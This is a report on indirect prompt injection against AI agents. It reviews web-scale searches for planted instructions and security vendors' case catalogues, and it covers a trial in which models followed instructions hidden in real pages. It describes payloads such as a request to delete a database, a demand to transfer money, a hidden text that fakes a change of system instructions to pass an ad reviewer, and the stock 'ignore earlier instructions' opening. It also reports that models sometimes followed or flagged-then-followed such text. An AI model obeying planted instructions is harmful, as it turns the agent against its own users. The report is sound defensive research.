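# Attacks on AI systems seen so far, and why mass compromises of AI agents remain rare

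## Attacks on AI systems and how they are observed

An attack on an AI system either makes the system act for someone other than its owner or user, or steals the system or something it holds. Much of the recent concern is about AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them browse the web, send mail or run code. Agents routinely work on text written by strangers, and they can be made to follow instructions in that text. Security researchers have called this weakness prompt injection since 2022, and they regularly find it in products. Yet there are few publicly known cases in which one method made the agents of many organisations act against their owners. Judging what that rarity means requires knowing how the attacks work and who can see them.

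### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model generates text by computing which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next given everything in its input, adding one, and repeating. A developer who builds a product on a model writes standing instructions for it. The product combines these with the user's request and any outside material the task needs, such as a web page or an email, and sends everything to the model as a single sequence. Developers can put labels around the outside material, and training can make a model favour the developer's instructions over anything that follows. But the labels are also text, and training only shifts probabilities. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is only ever a "next token", with no inherent difference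 between an instruction and a piece of data.

Older technologies had a similar flaw. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares language models with a telephone network that carried voices and control signals on the same line, so that a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. AT&T fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, a design that became a telephone standard in the 1980s. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of a request is data, so that the database engine can never run that part as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent and may never get one. This argument is based on how the models work, so it gives good reason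 to doubt that a complete fix is possible, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed against a particular product.

In a direct prompt injection, the user gives the model the harmful instruction. An indirect prompt injection requires no access to the system. An outsider places instructions in content that the system will later read during normal work, hoping it will serve the outsider instead of its user. For example, if a recruiter screens applications with a language model, a job applicant could hide an instruction to the model in a CV.

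Suppose an AI assistant summarises incoming mail, and a supplier writes that a delivery will come on Thursday instead of Tuesday. At the foot of the message, in white text on a white background, the supplier has added a request to end any summary with a remark about the weather. The recipient sees only the delivery news. The assistant's software extracts the text without its formatting, so the model receives the developer's instruction to summarise, the delivery news and the hidden request as one run of plain text. The model may summarise only the delivery news, point out the odd request, or follow it and add a remark about the weather. The outcome can depend on the model, the wording and how the software presents the email.

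The harm a hidden request can do depends on what the assistant is able to do. An assistant that can only write summaries could do little worse than mislead its reader, but one that can also search the mailbox and send messages could be made to find and send invoices or passwords. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about web agents. Because these agents navigate pages, choose tools and make decisions, malicious content can trigger unintended actions or expose private material as well as bias an answer.

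Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds privileges and can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that an agent's designer should assume an injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. On this view, the agent's permissions matter at least as much as the model's resistance to trickery, and the dependable limits are the ones that ordinary software enforces outside the model. One simple version, which David C quotes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, a mail assistant could summarise a supplier's message but could not search the mailbox or send anything while doing so. The rule is safe, but it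 makes the assistant much less useful, since people want it largely to act on their mail.

### AI as the tool and AI as the target

News about "AI attacks" often mixes attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a report series from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which follows hacking groups, covers these separately in its May edition, under "AI as a Tool" and "AI as a Target". Attackers using AI as a tool have a model find flaws in software, write malware or research their victims, who need not have any AI themselves. When AI is the target, the attacker goes after the victim's AI system, its components or its secrets. Most of the May edition concerns AI as a tool, as does much public reporting, so a rising count of AI-related attacks may be very weak evidence about whether agents are secure.

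Attacks on AI systems can be divided further into two kinds. AI-specific attacks change what the AI system does, as the hidden request in the email does. Others are ordinary theft or malware that happens to reach AI software. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a conventional program in the model's place. An ordinary mail program would store the white text in the supplier's email without acting on it, so that attack depends on the model. The compromise of LiteLLM, a widely used software component that connects applications to various companies' models, was of the second kind. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM and several other projects. The attackers planted a program that stole passwords and access keys, which did not require manipulating a model.

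Google Threat Intelligence Group mostly saw conventional attacks. In May it reported that leading models remained "highly resilient to direct compromise", while attackers targeted the connectors, libraries and add-ons around them with familiar supply-chain methods, which reach victims through software they already trust. Three months earlier, Google (2026) had reported no direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by advanced, typically state-backed groups, though it had seen private companies frequently try to copy models by querying them. By September, extortion gangs had also stolen models, prompts and AI source code and threatened to publish them, according to Google findings reported in *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026). These findings all come from Google, which sells both models and security services. They also don't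 rule out attacks on agents, because an agent can act on a planted request even if nobody has broken into the model it runs on.

Some attacks are hard to classify as AI-specific or conventional. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described QUIETVAULT, malware that steals developers' access tokens and then uses AI tools already installed on the infected machine to search for more secrets. Its use of the victim's own AI resembles an AI-specific attack, but the malware infects the machine and steals the tokens without that AI. Malicious add-ons for agents can also be hard to classify. OpenClaw, an agent platform with broad access to its user's computer, lets users install packages called skills. A malicious skill can contain hidden program code, written instructions for the agent, or both, and the attack is AI-specific only if it uses the instructions.

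### Grades of evidence

Headlines can describe a researcher's demonstration and a criminal attack in the same terms, so the scale below sorts the evidence into six grades by what it proves.

| Grade | What would prove it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known weakness | An account of the flaw that other specialists can check | Whether anyone can exploit it in a real product |
| Demonstration | A repeatable test in which researchers make a realistic system misbehave | Whether criminals will bother |
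| Preparation | Criminals' tools, sales offers or test files, or their scans for exposed systems | Whether anyone has used them on a victim |
| Attempt | A malicious instruction or package in a place where a real AI system could meet it | Whether a system did meet it, and what happened then |
| Compromise | Logs or other traces that tie the attack to an action the owner had not authorised | Whether the method works on anyone else |
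| Mass compromise | The same tie for many independent users or organisations, through one repeatable method | Often, the full number of victims |

Compromise is hard to prove because agents also make mistakes on their own, such as deleting the wrong folder. An investigator needs to know what content the agent took in and what it did next, and needs some reason to connect the two. Attempts are also hard to identify, because the purpose of a text can be unclear. Hidden text on a web page may come from a thief, a site owner who wants to keep AI systems away, or someone having fun.

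MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. ATLAS exists because conventional security models miss some of the routes of attack that AI opens (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of "technique maturity". A technique is feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise or on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The realized level therefore does not distinguish techniques used against one victim from those used against ten thousand.

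Some other definitions of an attack include events that the six-grade scale would place lower. CVSS, the common scoring system for software flaws, has a category called "Attacked". According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks such flaws, a flaw qualifies if an attack kit for it is sold on the dark web. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a list of flaws under active exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that CISA counts failed attempts, even one against a decoy, but excludes scanning and published demonstrations. Both definitions are suited to helping administrators decide what to repair first, but a flaw can meet either one without criminals having subverted any agent.

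### What counts as large-scale

Whether an attack on AI systems is large-scale depends on how many independent victims it has, whether the attacker can repeat the method without starting afresh each time, how much the victims lose, and whether the attacker had to subvert the AI to succeed. If an assistant serving ten thousand employees of one company fails, that counts as one independent victim. A malicious instruction copied on to a thousand web pages does not amount to a thousand victims either. No agreed number of victims makes an attack large-scale, but the exact threshold hardly matters here.

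An attack can have some of these four features without the others. MITRE (2023) cites an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of over $77 million. The attackers had to fool the AI, but this was only one institution's system. The method used in the LiteLLM affair could reach a great many organisations but did not involve fooling a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work, but they belonged to the attackers. A mass compromise of AI agents in the full sense would have many independent victims, one reusable method and real losses, and its success would depend on the victims' agents doing what the attacker wanted.

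### Ways of observing attacks

Investigators who respond to break-ins have the best chance of proving a compromise, because they can examine the victim's logs and machines. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, is based on more than 500,000 hours of such investigations in 2025. However, these investigators see only cases in which the victim noticed something and called for help.

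Product telemetry, the records that security products and online services collect automatically, covers far more systems but in far less detail. According to CyberInsider, Google's September threat report draws on detections by Google's own platform defences, along with incident response and the tracking of known groups. Products often stop what they detect, so a detection is evidence of an attempt, not necessarily of a successful attack. Products also record only what their makers designed them to recognise.

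Honeypots are decoy systems that imitate real services. Legitimate users have no reason to visit them, so almost all the traffic they receive is suspect. They are good at catching scans and automated attempts, but they provide little evidence of what would have happened to a real agent with access to its owner's files.

AI companies can examine how customers use their models and find abuse that nobody else could see. They mainly find attackers using AI as a tool. Anthropic states that its published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. The same publication lists prompt injection against LiteLLM and OpenClaw installations among opportunistic attacks, but it gives no victim or outcome, so this is evidence of an attempt at most.

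Monitoring criminal forums gives the earliest view of attacks. *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, describes tools on sale from about $150 a month that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. One tool hides the instructions in an email as white text on a white background. A malicious invitation can appear in a victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, and an agent may then summarise it unprompted. Sellers have good reason to exaggerate, but Proofpoint shows samples of what the tools produce, which is solid evidence that criminals are preparing for such attacks. Proofpoint also concedes that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation, and suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

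Finally, researchers search stored copies of public web pages for planted instructions. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of one month's collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then checked the matches partly by hand and rejected about half, many of them tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Google ran a similar search and used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. SecurityWeek reports that the remaining matches included pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to deter AI agents, as well as malicious attacks. A crawl can cover a billion pages, but not mailboxes or companies' private files, and a search for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. These searches also don't show whether any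 agent acted on the instructions.

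## Instructions planted on web pages

Planted instructions are rare on the public web, and most come from site owners who want to annoy, detect or turn away AI systems. The main evidence is from Khodayari and colleagues, who ran the largest search of the open web that gives both the number of cases found and the number of pages searched. Security companies have published smaller collections that look more sinister, partly because of how the companies chose their cases.

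### How common they are

Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, spread across 24.8 million hosts (a host is one named site or server). Their phrase list matched 27,860 passages on 999 hosts. After checking, 12,075 cases remained, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about 8 in every million pages and about 11 in every million hosts.

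At that rate, an agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would come across a planted instruction about once every four months. But real agents don't browse at random, and the rate varied by site. It was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond the top 100,000. Job listings, web hosting and shopping had higher rates, even among some fairly popular sites, while banking and air travel had low ones.

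The page rate and the host rate are both needed because the pages on one host may reflect one person's decision or many people's. An owner who adds a line to a site's standard layout puts it on every page, and counting by host correctly records this as one event. On a job board, each page may have a different author, so counting the board as one host hides how many people added such a line.

News reports and other researchers often cite a larger number from the same study, 15,387 cases. It includes results from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines. The team searched both services for server responses containing the phrases and got back only the matches. The cases from these services can't be turned into a rate because there is no record of how many responses lacked the phrases.

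They also distort the host count. Censys and Shodan supplied about a fifth of the cases but 86% of the hosts. One text, which tells a model to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Common Crawl yielded only 285 hosts, so at least 733 of the 1,018 must have come from Censys and Shodan. Almost the same number of hosts send an HTTP header labelled X-LLM, so the text is probably in that header. One operator with a thousand machines could have produced this, or one software product with the header built in.

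*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) compares its own data with a rate of roughly 13 per million pages for the open web. That rate is wrong because it divides all 15,300 or so cases by 1.2 billion, although some cases were found outside those 1.2 billion addresses, and it counts cases as if they were pages. The figure of 8 per million is sounder, but it is a minimum because the search could find only explicit instructions in wording that the team had anticipated.

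### Who writes them and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the cases. Another 17.6% were in material that other people publish on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users. The last group is the closest to the familiar fear that a stranger will plant an instruction on a site the agent's user trusts. It had only 220 cases, but they were spread over 81 of the 285 hosts.

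Most of these texts were placed by the sites' own operators rather than by intruders or vandals, though an operator can also be a criminal. More than half of the operators' instructions were in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before a page and that browsers don't display. An agent that gives its model only the page's text would not pass these lines on, so many of these instructions may never reach a model.

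Khodayari and colleagues then sorted the cases by purpose. These counts cover the full set of 15,387, including the finds from Censys and Shodan.

| Purpose | Cases | Hosts | What the text typically asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Random numbers, endless repetition or, much less often, a destructive command |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | No copying of personal details, or no training on the owner's work |
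| Bot identification | 3,096 | 245 | A telltale phrase in a reply, or a visit to an address the owner watches |
| Unclear override | 2,632 | 121 | Some other task, with no evident point |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise for a product, a citation, or a high mark for a job applicant |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | The system's standing instructions or its secret keys |

The rows add up to 20,249 because a text can have more than one purpose. One example is a request for random numbers, followed by a statement that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The team lists it under data protection, though requests for random numbers are also the most common kind of disruption. They class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil a scraper's data could write either. The 8,894 disruptive cases are therefore a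 poor estimate of the number of attacks on users.

Instructions meant to identify bots are easier to interpret. A job application form may tell any AI filling it in to include an odd phrase, which shows the recruiter that no human wrote the answer. Another page, set up as a trap, asks the model to fetch a specific URL and attach its own name and the answer to a sum, so that the owner learns what kind of system visited.

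Reputation cases have victims more often, since a user may get a slanted summary and never know it. Many also come from the same few hosts. Of the 1,521 texts, 542 try to make models cite a page as a source, and all of these come from only two hosts. The 48 texts that try to promote a job applicant come from 23 hosts.

Only 13 cases were attempts to steal data. Nine of these were attempts to get a system's standing instructions, which may be embarrassing to lose but seldom cost anyone money, and four were attempts to get secrets such as access keys. Another 157 cases, counted under disruption, contain commands to delete files or database tables. These could do real damage if an agent with the right access followed them, but they appear on just 24 hosts, and some read as jokes or as curses on scrapers.

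### Repetition and age

The wording is very repetitive. Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts that shared most of their words and got 363 templates, of which 54 account for 95% of all cases and 144 occur only once. Much of the repetition seems to come from a few hosts using the same text on many pages, rather than from many attackers sharing a kit. Of the ten templates found on the most pages, five appear on only one or two hosts each. Those five account for 4,274 cases, more than a quarter of the total, and come from at most six hosts.

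Some templates do spread, and the most frequent one, which asks for random numbers, is on 373 hosts. But people copy jokes and protest notices from each other, and the stock opening that tells a model to ignore its earlier instructions has been famous for years. The team says its data "does not show coordination", though the team does see planting instructions becoming routine.

They also argue that defenders could achieve a lot by filtering for the 54 templates. That would work on this collection, but it contains only texts that a phrase list could find, and hardly any of them were written to steal anything. A thief who used new wording would get past both the search and the filter.

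The team checked the age of the texts by looking up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93% already had a planted instruction at that time. The share was 77% at six months and 66% at a year. Most of the texts are therefore fairly old, which fits standing notices better than short-lived scams.

These percentages don't show how long an instruction usually lasts, because the team started from pages that still had one in October 2025 and so missed any that had appeared and vanished before then. Instructions looked less durable when the team reloaded pages in January 2026. About a third of those embedded in page elements had gone, for instance because a listing had expired or a form had changed. That check left out instructions in headers, which may last longer.

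### Google's search for malicious cases

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl, covering several monthly collections of two to three billion pages each. The post gives no count of raw matches or confirmed cases.

Google's categories, which include pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems out, largely agree with those of Khodayari and colleagues. One site owner lured AI systems to a page that streams endless text, presumably to waste their time and money. Google also has a category for helpful guidance, where site owners ask AI systems to add relevant context to a summary. Khodayari and colleagues have no such category, and their phrase list leaned towards instructions that override others, so it would have missed most polite requests.

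Only a small number of texts tried to steal data, and the example Google shows is a site author's experiment. Others tried to delete all the files on a user's machine, but Google thought the example it shows was unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, although anyone could have copied them by the time of its search. This lack of use is decent evidence that few people were seriously trying to steal from agents through ordinary web pages, at least in the places that Common Crawl reaches.

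The same post reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is weak evidence of a trend, though commentators have made much of it, because it compares only two dates and the pages in Common Crawl differ from month to month. The post gives no count, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The 170 cases of data theft and destructive commands in the academic study offer a rough guide. If Google's malicious category was of similar size, allowing for its larger collections, a 32% rise would mean roughly a hundred extra texts, possibly on a handful of sites. An increase is still plausible, and Google expects both the number and the quality of attempts to grow as agents become more useful targets.

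### The security companies' catalogues

Companies that sell protection have tended to publish striking examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, presents twelve numbered cases, alongside a fraudulent advert with hidden text meant to get it past an AI reviewer. Four of the twelve are attempts to make an agent spend its user's money on a subscription, a donation or a pair of running shoes, or transfer $5,000 to the page's author. Another promotes a fake betting site as the official one. One page contains an instruction for the AI to delete its database, another has commands that would wipe a machine's files and crash it, and a third has a request for a company's contact data. The other four are milder, and include a spa's request for only good reviews and a page with an instruction to produce the word "cabbage" five million times.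 Khodayari and colleagues also print the cabbage example.

Unit 42 grades severity by what would happen if the instruction worked, because it had little information about which ones did. A hidden comment on a small website that tells an AI to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no system that reads it can delete a database. This is a reasonable way to rank potential harm, but readers can easily assume the ratings describe harm that occurred.

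Unit 42's percentages are hard to use for a similar reason. Irrelevant output was the most common aim at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and evasion of AI moderation at 9.5%. Irrelevant output also came first in the academic study. But Unit 42 gives neither the total number of cases nor the number of pages it examined, so 28.6% could be 6 cases out of 21 or 600 out of 2,100. Its data also come from a company whose products look for dangerous sites, which may explain why destructive instructions have a far larger share than the roughly 1% in the academic set.

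The two collections also differ in how often the instructions were concealed. Visible plain text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible cases, about 5% of those embedded in page elements. At least part of this gap comes from different definitions. The academic team counted text as non-visible if its contrast with the background fell below the usual accessibility standard, which plenty of pale grey small print would fail to meet. They also counted text outside the visible part of the window as non-visible, whereas Unit 42 treats a message in a page's footer as visible. Text classed as hidden in these studies was therefore not necessarily hidden on purpose.

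Forcepoint, another security company, ran a still narrower search. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages found by searching for four English phrases, two of which nearly duplicated the other two. Unit 42 had already listed one of these pages, which contains a request for $5,000. Another has a request for donations in hidden metadata, and a third has a request for an access key.

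Several of the ten look like messages from ordinary site owners. A blog invokes copyright and tells the AI to write a poem about corn instead of answering. Another credits its author by name and asks the AI to repeat the word "cows". A third site labels its hidden comment AI "funnies". Sewani suspects the label is a disguise, but it may be accurate. The page that asks for a key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking contests call the answer to a puzzle, so its author may have wanted to stop contestants from cheating. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the post documents only text on pages and no agent that acted on it, so these are attempts.

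Sewani concludes from wording shared by several sites that the pattern suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". This inference is weak because searching for a fixed phrase guarantees some resemblance among the results. The instructions on the ten sites also have unrelated aims, and nothing in the post connects the sites' owners. The academic data show how a template can produce hundreds of cases on one site with no organisation behind it. One of the largest single-host templates in those data, which sends users to a named site and then tells the model to stop, closely resembles one of Sewani's ten. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, an article on both sets of findings, notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

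A link between the people who benefit, such as a shared payment account or shared infrastructure, would be better evidence of organisation. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* contains some evidence of this kind. Zscaler, also a security company, found a site with documentation for a Python library, tuned to appear high in search results when a programmer or a coding agent looks for that library. According to hidden text and metadata on the site, buying a $3 licence key will fix a certain error. The buyer can pay by card or in cryptocurrency, and after a cryptocurrency payment the site generates a fake key. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) for July reasonably put the findings under a heading about agents getting "phished".

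The library's code was on GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss software. The account behind it had ten repositories, or project folders, which led to ten similar sites. One was the running-shoe shop from Unit 42's March catalogue, which had looked like an isolated case. Zscaler still listed the shop months later. The method is repeatable and appears to have one operator, which the shared phrases alone could not show.

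It is much less clear whether the method earned any money. The cryptocurrency wallet on the documentation site had received payments, but they were larger than the amount listed on the site, and Zscaler suspects they came from an earlier scam. The site also shows its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount could have come from a person. The hidden text on the shoe page describes the purchase as part of a test. That may be a trick to make the model more likely to comply, but the page could also be a researcher's experiment.

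Zscaler's second case is a copy of the website of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The copy contains hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it as the authoritative address for DeBank, including when people ask whether DeBank is safe. Here the attacker would use the model to reach a human victim, much like a manipulated search engine.

The counts in these catalogues can't be added together because some sites appear in more than one. The overlap may only show that the companies look in the same places, since they search for similar phrases and read each other's posts. If they had searched independently, this much overlap among a few dozen cases would suggest that few such sites exist.

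### Newer searches and remaining blind spots

Two studies from November 2026 test weaknesses in the earlier methods. To see how much a phrase list misses or wrongly flags, Nakibly and Babo examined about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, where many projects now let AI agents sort reports and review code. In one month of this material, a phrase list much like the academic one left 123 candidates after some filtering, but 116 were false positives because people on GitHub often discuss prompt injection.

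So they searched for hidden text instead. GitHub doesn't display some parts of a text, such as comments in the page code, but an agent that reads the raw version receives them. After two rounds of sorting by AI models and a check by hand, 2,281 texts addressed to AI systems remained, or 16 per million items. Two thirds were notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one per 3.3 million items.

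People checked the second AI model's results by hand and confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items it had labelled as attacks. The other 11 attacks were among items it had put in a milder category. Google also had people review its results, so the same error rate may not apply to them, but a count of attacks that relies on an AI classifier alone deserves little confidence.

The rate of such hidden text on GitHub more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new reports and code changes. The projects' notes to their own agents grew fivefold in the same four months, so the rise is not evidence that attacks are increasing. The rapid growth in harmless hidden text will make the few attacks harder to find.

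The other study concerns cloaking, in which a site shows one page to AI systems and another to everyone else. Khodayari and colleagues concede that they would miss cloaking, because Common Crawl visits under its own name. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited 4,705 of the most popular sites, requesting the same pages at almost the same moment while posing as an ordinary browser and as various AI systems. Four sites gave the AI systems text addressed to them that the browser didn't get. Three offered help with documentation, and the fourth, a large news publisher, added a bank's sponsored copy.

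Of 77 sites with wording that seemed to address AI systems, 76 also showed it to browsers, so cloaking probably hides little from a crawler on popular sites. The test is weaker evidence about criminal sites, because a fraudulent site is unlikely to be among the most popular and a careful operator could check whether a visitor's network address belongs to an AI company. Chen and colleagues could imitate the names of AI systems but not their addresses, except in a few hundred requests made through Anthropic's own page-fetching tool.

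Those 77 sites are 1.6% of the sample, more than a thousand times the host rate in the Common Crawl study. The rate is probably higher mainly because Chen and colleagues used a much broader word list, which includes any statement that one product is preferable to others. About 70 sites also steer AI systems openly through llms.txt, a file that some site owners publish as a guide for language models. These sites use it to say how a model should describe them or which of their products it should recommend. Whether to count this as prompt injection or advertising is a judgment call, and it affects any estimate of how common prompt injection is.

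These searches have other gaps that remain untested. The phrases these teams have published are in English, and Khodayari and colleagues say they may have missed instructions in other languages. Unit 42 did find commands repeated in several languages, but these made up only about 2% of the techniques it counted for getting past a model's safeguards. It also found instructions that a script decodes only once the page is open, which a search of stored text for known phrases would miss. Neither large search of Common Crawl covers instructions inside images.

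The largest gap in the searches is that Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has seen planted instructions on social media and is leaving them for a separate study. The searches may also miss sites run by some of the owners most hostile to AI, since those owners are likely to refuse the crawler too.

Surveys of the open web don't cover private documents and mail, where rates could be very different. Nakibly and Babo cite a study of job applications that found planted instructions in about 1% of CVs. That is over a thousand times the rate for pages on the open web, because an applicant can guess that a machine will read the CV and has something definite to gain. A thief who writes to a company's mail assistant is in a similar position, and the tools that Proofpoint found on sale are made for this kind of attack.

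## How often planted instructions succeed

Searching stored pages can show how many planted instructions there are but not what effect they have, so Khodayari and colleagues also gave some of the texts from their collection to language models and checked what the models did.

### A trial with instructions from real pages

The team kept one page for each distinct text and drew 100 of these pages at random. They gave each page, in four formats, to 13 models and asked for a summary, making 5,200 runs in total. They read every answer to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of summarising the page.

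The formats reflect different ways products prepare a page for a model. Some products strip out the page's code and pass on plain text. Others pass on the HTML, including comments that browsers don't display. A snapshot records the structure of the page as a browser renders it, and a raw response is everything the server sent, including headers.

Models followed the instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The table splits these runs by model type and, separately, by page format. Anyone can download an open model, while a closed model is available only as a service.

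| Group | Runs | Followed the instruction | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% |
| Medium open models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Closed models | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Plain text | 1,300 | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1,300 | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1,300 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 1,300 | 0.2% | 25.8% |

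Small models reading plain text followed the most planted instructions, at 8.0%. The other model classes followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the instructions in plain text and very few in the other formats. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the higher rates in plain text to the loss of formatting clues. A model reading HTML can tell that a sentence is in a comment or has the same colour as the background. Once software has converted the page to plain text, that sentence looks like any other, as the white text in the supplier's email does.

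Errors also lower the measured rates. The HTML or raw version of a page was often too long for the model to take in at once. Runs that ended this way produced no usable answer, so they count as failures of the planted instruction. Excluding them raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and for raw responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%. Both are still well below the rate for plain text, so the errors explain only a little of the difference. The true correction may be somewhat larger, because small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the easiest to mislead.

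Plain text leaves out HTTP headers, which is another reason the plain-text figure of 3.9% may be too low. If the sample included any instructions from headers, the models never received them in that format, so they followed more than 3.9% of the instructions they did receive.

The trial gives good evidence that small models are more likely to follow planted instructions, but not enough evidence to rank the others. The 0.6% for closed models comes from five runs on two models. Planted instructions succeeded 14 times on large models and 12 times on medium ones, even though the large models had fewer runs, but a single weak model could have caused that difference. All the models read the same 100 texts, so one unusually persuasive text could have added several successes.

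Closed models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of their runs, and small models in 4.8%. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

The models tested had no tools and could only write text, so they could not have carried out a command to delete files or send money. Khodayari and colleagues state that other tasks could be more or less vulnerable, and that they did not test whether influencing a summary would also affect an agent's later actions. A finished product may ask its user to confirm a purchase, which makes an attack harder. But an agent that reads a page to find out what to do next may follow a planted instruction more readily than a model that is only summarising, because the agent is already looking for instructions.

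Each distinct text was equally likely to be selected, so the 1.6% is an average over wordings found on the web, few of which were written for theft. It is a poor guide to how often a thief could succeed with a text written for one particular product.

### Adverts, job applications and malware analysis

AI systems that screen adverts, CVs or suspicious files are more attractive targets than an agent that happens to visit a website. The attacker can expect the system to read the planted text and needs only one favourable decision from it, so the attack can work even if the system has no tools.

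The fraudulent advert in Unit 42's catalogue is an example. Unit 42 first reported it in December 2025. The page sells "military glasses" with a bogus discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text imitates a change of system instructions, claims that a compliance team has already checked the advert, and repeats a word of approval. A human buyer would never see this text and would have no use for it, so the intention is unusually clear.

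Unit 42 presents the case under a heading about the first real-world "bypass" of AI advert review, but then writes that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad-checker. The attempt had a clear criminal purpose, but the page being online doesn't show that an AI reviewer had approved it, or even read it.

Far more data is available on hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector searched each PDF for barely visible text, such as tiny or white lettering, then used a language model to judge whether someone had hidden it to influence screening. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%.

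The team calls this a lower bound, which is doubtful. Their hand checks suggest about 14% of the flags were false, often because of decorative text or leftovers from file conversion. They also inspected 100 CVs that two detectors had passed as clean and found nothing hidden. But that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would mean several times as many missed CVs as flagged ones. The real share could be slightly below 1% or well above it.

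Only 9.5% of the flagged CVs in a set from July 2024 to November 2025 contained instructions, and 4.3% in another set that goes back to 2019. That comes to about 140 CVs, or 7 in 10,000 of all the CVs checked. The other flagged CVs contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advert. An ordinary keyword search would count those words too, so the trick doesn't depend on a language model. So the 1% that Nakibly and Babo cite is mostly hidden keywords, and actual instructions were roughly ninety times as common in these CVs as on the open web, not over a thousand times.

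In the set that starts in 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text was already between 0.6% and 0.8% before AI screening became common. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of discovery caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either. Their abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 but not the latest figures. In the other set, the number of manipulated CVs kept growing because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

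Nobody knows whether any of these texts won anyone an interview. The CVs came without a record of hiring decisions, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the attacks on working systems. They hypothesize that hidden skills may work better than hidden commands, because hiring software usually sorts a CV into fields such as skills and education before scoring it, and a stray command could be lost in the sorting. *ResumeShield* (2026), which introduces a set of tests for screening systems, wrongly presents this hypothesis as a result of the study.

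Filters are unlikely to have stopped most of the hidden text. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 CVs, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found 7 of the 100 and PromptGuard found 5. DataSentinel found 87, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. These tools mostly look for commands, so they can miss a hidden list of programming languages, which reads like any other part of a CV.

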